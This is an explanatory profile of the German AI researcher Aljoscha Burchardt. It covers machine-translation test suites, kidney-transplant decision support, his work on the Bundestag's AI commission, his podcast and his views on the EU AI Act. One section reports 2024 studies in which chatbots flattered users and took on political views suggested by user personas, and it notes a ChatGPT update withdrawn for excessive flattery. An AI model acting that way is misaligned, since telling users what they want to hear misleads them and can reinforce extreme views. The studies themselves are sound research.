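For example, the German noun *Gericht* can mean a court or a dish. In *Das Gericht gestern Abend war lecker* ("The dish last night was delicious"), only the second meaning makes sense. A program accepts the English translation if it contains "dish" or "meal" and rejects it if it contains "court". If the translation contains none of these words, a person decides. The program ignores the rest of the sentence, so a translation can pass even if it has mistakes elsewhere.

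*Fine-grained evaluation of German-English Machine Translation based on a Test Suite* (Macketanz, Avramidis and colleagues, 2018) compares 16 systems on 5,000 sentences. Language professionals wrote the sentences to cover 106 linguistic phenomena, with particular attention to verb tenses. Burchardt was the third of four authors.

In 2020 the group tested that year's WMT systems on about 5,500 sentences covering 107 phenomena. Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues report in *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020) that the manual checks took 45 hours. Two systems, Tohoku and Huoshan, were significantly more accurate than the others. Most systems that had also taken part in 2019 had improved, but when the researchers averaged the results across groups of phenomena, the best system of 2020 was not significantly better than the best of 2019.

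All the systems had trouble with idioms, the pluperfect and resultative constructions such as *das Glas leer trinken* (literally "to drink the glass empty"), weaknesses that a single overall score would not have shown.

These results are for systems that are now out of date. In 2023 Shushen Manakhimova and colleagues, not including Burchardt, tested GPT-4 with an updated test suite. GPT-4 did about as well as the best specialised systems at translating between German and English, but idioms and resultative constructions were still among the weakest areas for translation into English.

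In 2025, WMT's organisers deliberately chose harder texts, as Burchardt and his co-authors had recommended for test suites in 2016. They also gave the systems whole documents to translate. A suite of separate sentences cannot show whether a system keeps its terminology consistent between paragraphs, so it covers only part of what current systems have to do.

### Decision support in medicine

In 2018 Burchardt and Uszkoreit edited *IT für soziale Inklusion* ("IT for Social Inclusion"), a German book on how digital technology can help people take part in society. Burchardt later joined a group of computer scientists, doctors and ethicists who studied AI in the care of kidney transplant patients.

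The group trained a program on the routine records of 1,516 patients to estimate the risk that a patient's body will reject a transplanted kidney or that the kidney will fail. *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system* (2022) compared doctors' assessments of patients with and without the program's help. With it, the doctors' estimates moved closer to the program's, but they did not become significantly better at identifying who was at risk.

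One possible reason is that doctors do not find its explanations useful. In *An Annotated Corpus of Textual Explanations for Clinical Decision Support* (2022), Roller, Burchardt and colleagues had doctors estimate patients' risks and give their reasons in a few sentences. The researchers compared these reasons with the program's explanations, which listed the measurements that had most influenced its estimate.

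For *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022), the group interviewed experienced kidney specialists who had tried such a system. The doctors wanted better explanations and more control. They also stressed the importance of their own clinical judgement and of deciding with the patient. Interviews like these can't show how common such concerns are among doctors.

The PRIMA-AI trial studies shared decisions between doctors and kidney transplant patients. When a transplanted kidney fails, the patient needs dialysis or another transplant, but doctors often do not discuss these options in advance. According to the 2024 protocol, the trial was to include 122 patients with poor kidney function at one German transplant centre. All patients receive the usual care, but the doctors of a randomly chosen group also see the program's estimate of the risk that the kidney will fail within a year.

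The main measure is the share of patients who have discussed their options with a doctor after 12 months, so the trial tests whether a warning leads to a conversation, not whether it keeps the kidney working longer. According to the protocol, first results were expected to be ready for submission in 2025.

The group has also examined whether medical programs work equally well for different patients. Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) analysed several prediction tasks in *One Size Fits None* and found that accuracy varied with patients' characteristics, even where overall performance was good. They recommend testing a program on each patient subgroup before a hospital adopts it, so that doctors can take its weaknesses into account and developers know what to improve. Burchardt was one of 13 authors.

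### Chatbots that agree with their users

Two studies from 2024 dealt with chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. In one, *Large Language Models Are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues gave five chatbots statements of opinion and recorded whether each reply agreed or disagreed. All five tended to agree, some more than others. The researchers compared this to social media, where critics had long complained that people mostly see views like their own.

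In *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues (2024) examined how information about a user changes a chatbot's answers to political questions. They gave language models short biographies of German politicians and voters, and the models tended to adopt the views that the biographies suggested. Personas from some parties, including the far-right Alternative für Deutschland, had a stronger influence. In contrast to earlier studies, larger models were not more inclined to agree than smaller ones.

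The word "radicalize" in the title refers to the chatbots' answers. The researchers did not test whether real voters became more extreme after reading them. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the differences between individual chatbots are now mainly of historical interest. But the underlying problem persisted. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it had made the chatbot too flattering.

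## Advising parliament and explaining AI to the public

### The study commission

An Enquete Commission advises the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, on a subject that parliament will deal with for years. It belongs to parliament, unlike the Data Ethics Commission and the Digital Council, which advised the German government on AI at about the same time. The commission on AI had 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts nominated by the parliamentary groups.

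The liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP) nominated Burchardt to the commission. The day after its first meeting, at the 2018 panel published in FIfF-Kommunikation, he said he belonged to no party and was there as a scientist. He expected the members to learn about AI together, agree on what they meant by it, and identify its opportunities and the uses Germany should rule out.

The Greens wanted every meeting to be open to the public. Burchardt said he often agreed with them, but not on this. He thought politicians sometimes needed to speak frankly behind closed doors, and he wanted to be able to say something without his boss watching on television. He added that Coca-Cola did not let outsiders sit in on its marketing strategy discussions either. Constanze Kurz, the moderator, doubted that one could compare parliament with a company.

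The commission did much of its work in six project groups, which covered the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists Burchardt in the groups on the economy and the media. He held the FDP's only full seat in both, with the member of parliament Mario Brandenburg as his deputy.

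Burchardt told ADDITIVE in 2020 that the politicians in the commission were well informed and largely agreed on what worked and what was problematic. But they often complained to him that they had little say on AI in their own parliamentary groups, where colleagues did not want to deal with it.

### What his two groups recommended

The economy group met from February to September 2019, and the Bundestag published a summary of the group's provisional results that December. Most members wanted the state to spend more on AI, especially on start-ups, applied research and computing infrastructure. Germany planned to spend 3 billion euros by 2025, more than France or Britain, but the Chinese city of Tianjin alone planned to spend 12.8 billion. The group also proposed "regulatory sandboxes", such as a particular hospital or motorway where researchers could test systems under lighter rules, and pools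 in which companies could share data.

Members disagreed on some basic questions. A minority wanted public money only for AI that serves the common good. The Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens rejected the view that data protection was an obstacle for German companies. The group also lacked generally accepted figures separating the effects of AI from those of digitalisation as a whole.

The media group worked on subjects closer to Burchardt's research. According to its provisional results, which the Bundestag published in September 2020, the group wanted publishers to label AI-written texts, an independent body to help journalists, police and companies check whether recordings were genuine, and large platforms to give researchers access to their data.

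The group advised strongly against the routine use of upload filters without human control. These filters check what users post for copyright violations. A program can recognise a clip from a particular film even if someone has mirrored the picture, but it cannot reliably tell whether the user has a licence or whether the context makes the use legal. Hate speech filters had a similar weakness because they misjudged irony, allusion and quotation.

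Other parts of the analysis soon went out of date. The group thought it highly unlikely that a social bot could influence a political debate by constantly posting automatically generated comments, because debates depend on context and their vocabulary keeps changing. Language models have since removed this technical obstacle, although convincing comments do not necessarily change votes. Two years before ChatGPT appeared, the group also described automated journalism as inserting sports results or weather data into stock sentences, and expected programs to do only such routine writing for the time being.

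The group was more cautious about effects on voters and called for research into personalised news and political advertising. Burchardt was similarly cautious about Cambridge Analytica, the company that used Facebook data in political campaigns. He told ADDITIVE that it was still unclear whether such companies had much influence or had merely exaggerated it, and that he wanted more researchers who knew both the technology and the social sciences.

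Both summaries give the majority's position, so Burchardt's membership does not prove that he supported every recommendation.

### The final report

A photograph from the Bundestag (2020) shows Burchardt on the first panel when the commission presented its results in Berlin on 28 September 2020. The final report followed a month later. Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members who compiled extracts from it for trade unionists, count 94 meetings, about 800 pages and 71 separate opinions, in which members recorded their disagreement. It is not clear from these totals whether Burchardt signed any of the opinions. In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung*, a press release for the SPD, Röspel (2020) said the members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled for two years.

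The report still pleased both employers and unions. The president of the digital industry's association called it a reference work with lasting value (Bitkom (2020)). Lothar Schröder, a trade unionist on the commission, compared it with 21 demands from his union, ver.di, and marked 15 as met, including a ban on autonomous weapons. At the panel in 2018, Kurz had asked Burchardt whether the commission would discuss military uses at all, and he could not tell her.

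The commission also wanted anyone who uses a chatbot to disclose this. It wanted special requirements only for high-risk uses of AI, an approach the European Commission had proposed in a white paper earlier that year.

The commission concentrated on "weak" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, and considered it very unlikely that AI would approach human abilities in the short or medium term. Burchardt used the same distinction with clients, who often expected "strong" AI, a robot with an answer to every question. In 2026, a single language model can translate a contract, write software and advise a customer, so the distinction is much less helpful and the commission's forecast has held up poorly.

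### The podcast

At the panel in 2018 Burchardt called himself an *Erklärbär* ("explainer bear"), a joking German word for someone who patiently explains things. Since 2023 he has explained AI in *KI – und jetzt?* ("AI – and now?"), which he hosts with the journalist Nadia Kailouli. It began as a joint production of DFKI and rbb, the public broadcaster for Berlin and Brandenburg. DFKI has since announced a new season with a third partner, the Saarland broadcaster SR.

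rbb and DFKI (2023) promised a new episode of the podcast every Friday. Each one starts with a "case of the week" and has a guest who studies AI or works with it. A segment called "What the KI?!" covers absurd or entertaining uses of AI. Episodes from the first winter lasted 23 to 34 minutes.

One of these cases was a program that counts sea trout in underwater film so that researchers can measure how dams affect the trout's migration. The hosts and their guest, Oliver Zielinski, also discussed whether AI can be sustainable when it uses so much energy. Another episode featured Boris Eldagsen, a photographer who won a competition with an AI-generated picture and then turned down the prize to start a debate about AI and art.

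The podcast is also publicity for DFKI, which is involved in producing it, and some guests, such as the factory researcher Martin Ruskowski, work there. But the hosts also invited critics. In an episode on software that searches seized data for images of child abuse, Lajla Fetic of the Bertelsmann Foundation said too many questions about the tool remained open. The "What the KI?!" segment of the same episode covered a study of whether people could control superintelligent machines. The episode notes do not include Burchardt's own view of that risk.

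He also gives talks. His slides from May 2024 (Burchardt, 2024) start with how people learn. They pick up their native language and swimming implicitly, without being able to state the rules, but they learn foreign languages and arithmetic explicitly. The next slide is about how to make machines clever. The comparison is useful because AI can also be built in two ways, from examples or from written rules.

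### Fears and funding in 2018

At the 2018 panel, Burchardt contrasted public fears of AI with daily research. He thought people imagined AI as something like genetically modified maize, which spreads everywhere once someone has planted it. Besides the program that finds proper names, he described the work of colleagues in robotics, who were trying to make a robot let go of an object only once a person was holding it, so that the object would not fall on the person's foot.

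This answered only some of the fears. Kurz said that newspapers mostly reported on practical discrimination and on people not knowing how others reached decisions about them. Karen Ullrich, the other panellist, thought people were right to fear companies or states that exploited unsettled legal questions, such as who is liable when a system fails. The modest daily work of a laboratory does not answer these concerns, because they were about systems already in use.

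Burchardt also wanted people to stop blaming AI for everything digital. He said the online shopping that had ruined bookshops was an example of digitalisation, and that AI was involved only when a shop used it to recommend books or sort its customers. He would not have called every form of machine learning AI. He thought politicians made the opposite mistake by hoping that AI would make up for 30 years of neglected digitalisation, which he compared to the East German slogan about overtaking the West without catching up.

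He thought European research should do more than imitate Google and Facebook. In his view, machine learning was solving the easy problems, and Europe could develop methods that needed less data, were more transparent and made more use of existing knowledge. For instance, a program did not need to learn the laws of nature from data when physicists had already written them down. He admitted that this might sound scientifically naive.

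So far, developments in AI have not supported his view. The largest advances since 2018 have come from language models that learn from very large amounts of data, and nobody can fully explain how these models reach their answers. His dissertation had already shown how hard it was to get a clear benefit from hand-built knowledge.

Burchardt also had a financial interest in the question. When Ullrich called for more public money for research, he nodded vigorously. Kurz said this was not very surprising, since DFKI specialises in winning outside funding. She asked whether he considered research funding the commission's central task. He said no, but agreed that more funding was needed, because DFKI had to win its money that way. He thought the money the government had set aside for joint projects with France was far too little to catch up with China and the United States, and said he would like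 a budget for education and research similar to the one for defence.

His answer confirmed Kurz's point. Antonio Krüger, who became DFKI's chief executive in 2019, had the same interest and also sat on the commission, although not in the economy group that asked for more money for applied research. But Burchardt argued that outside funding need not serve only profit. He said that when large numbers of refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016, sponsors paid for a translation app that his group built.

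### Customer chatbots and the AI Act

In June 2020 Burchardt told ADDITIVE that chatbots still worked like Microsoft's animated paperclip and the IKEA chatbot from 2000. They worked only when they controlled the conversation by asking the questions. If a customer simply started talking, the program could not pick out the parts that mattered. He did not think AI could learn how a service conversation works from data alone, so people would have to build much of that knowledge into it.

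This was a fair description of most customer chatbots at the time, but not of those that followed. In the same month OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text, and in 2022 it released ChatGPT. Customers can now describe a problem in their own words, and a chatbot with access to the company's records can ask for missing details and look up an order. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a collection of interviews for ChatGPT's third anniversary in November 2025, lists customer support among the most common uses of ChatGPT in companies.

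Burchardt had also hoped that by 2030 software would help hotel staff answer unusual questions, such as where a guest at an expensive hotel could find a good chip shop. General chatbots could suggest such a shop years before 2030.

He was right that a service chatbot needs specific knowledge. A language model can produce a fluent answer that contradicts the company's rules. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts. Developers therefore give chatbots access to current company documents and have them pass difficult cases to staff. These measures reduce errors but do not eliminate them.

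By September 2023, when the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Burchardt was more worried about regulation. He warned in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) that if the legislation went really badly, "a simple customer dialog using a chatbot" would require a "boatload" of documentation and information, and that this would stifle innovation.

The Act that the EU passed in 2024 requires much less of a simple chatbot. Under Article 50, the main provision, users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. A hotel can usually do this in one sentence at the start of the chat. There has been more argument in Germany about who should enforce the article. A statement by the Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, the state premier's office, quotes private broadcasters who want the state media authorities to enforce it for media.

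The heavy documentation duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess whether someone should get a loan. A chatbot that answers questions about check-in times is not high-risk. Companies such as OpenAI must also document the large models behind many chatbots, but a hotel that uses such a chatbot does not have to.

Burchardt's warning was conditional, so this outcome does not prove him wrong. But the danger was probably always smaller than he suggested, since the European Commission's first draft, from 2021, also required little more than disclosure from ordinary chatbots.

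In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the hotel's chatbot, but it lends some support to the broader complaint that the Act required too much too soon.

### Smaller models and "trustworthy AI"

In his interview with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, Burchardt returned to the question of what Europe should build. Instead of knowledge-based methods, he now talked about smaller models for particular tasks, which need less data and electricity. He said companies should ask whether an ordinary search would do before using a large model like ChatGPT. He cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of greater efficiency, because it had made smaller models out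 of a large one.

The example also shows the limits of the idea, since someone has to build the large model first. Burchardt accepted that Europe needed large models of its own, but he objected to a policy that consisted mainly of building data centres, which he called a stimulus programme for "Nvidia and concrete". He said that a data centre alone did not make a technology leader and that Europe also needed data, skilled people and customers.

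Imanol Schlag, who helped lead the development of the Swiss language model Apertus, sees computing power as the main shortage. In the same collection, he argues that European researchers already have most of the necessary expertise and that larger models are generally better. But he thinks most companies want a cheap model that is good enough, and that a smaller, specialised one can often do the job. He and Burchardt therefore disagree more about what is holding Europe back than about small models.

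Burchardt also complained that companies paid too much attention to the American tech giants. He said they assumed that if ChatGPT could not solve a problem, nobody could, and did not consider a small project with DFKI or Fraunhofer, another German research organisation. Such projects may be a good idea, but they would also bring work to DFKI, his employer.

His strongest argument for using AI was that companies should use it to preserve what their experienced employees know about customers, procedures and the interpretation of laws. Many of these employees will soon retire, and without their knowledge, he argued, companies would all know the same things and become indistinguishable. He also warned that people who let ChatGPT find the contentious points in every document would eventually be unable to find them themselves.

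He described the AI Act's view of the technology as "monolithic", as if AI were always one big system. Rolf Schwartmann, another interviewee, defended the Act because it has stricter rules for greater risks. Those risk levels depend mainly on what people use AI for, whereas Burchardt wanted more attention to how developers build it. The Act gives some attention to this through additional rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

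In June 2026 Burchardt questioned the term "trustworthy AI" in the podcast interview that MCML announced. The term was still current in German politics that month, when a Bundestag committee reported on a Green motion to "enable trustworthy artificial intelligence" by putting the AI Act into practice faster (Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026)). His own economy group had used the term in 2019, when it recommended winning the public's trust through trustworthy AI.

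MCML's summary does not explain his doubts beyond saying that he drew attention to the more basic question of what role AI should play in society. One well-known objection comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write the EU's ethics guidelines and then criticised them in 2019, arguing that only people, not machines, can be trustworthy. Burchardt may have had something similar in mind, or he may have meant that the term had become an empty slogan.

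He was nevertheless optimistic about Europe. He said AI mainly exposed existing weaknesses in administration, business and healthcare. He saw cooperation between people and machines as a chance to find better ways of working instead of just digitising old processes.
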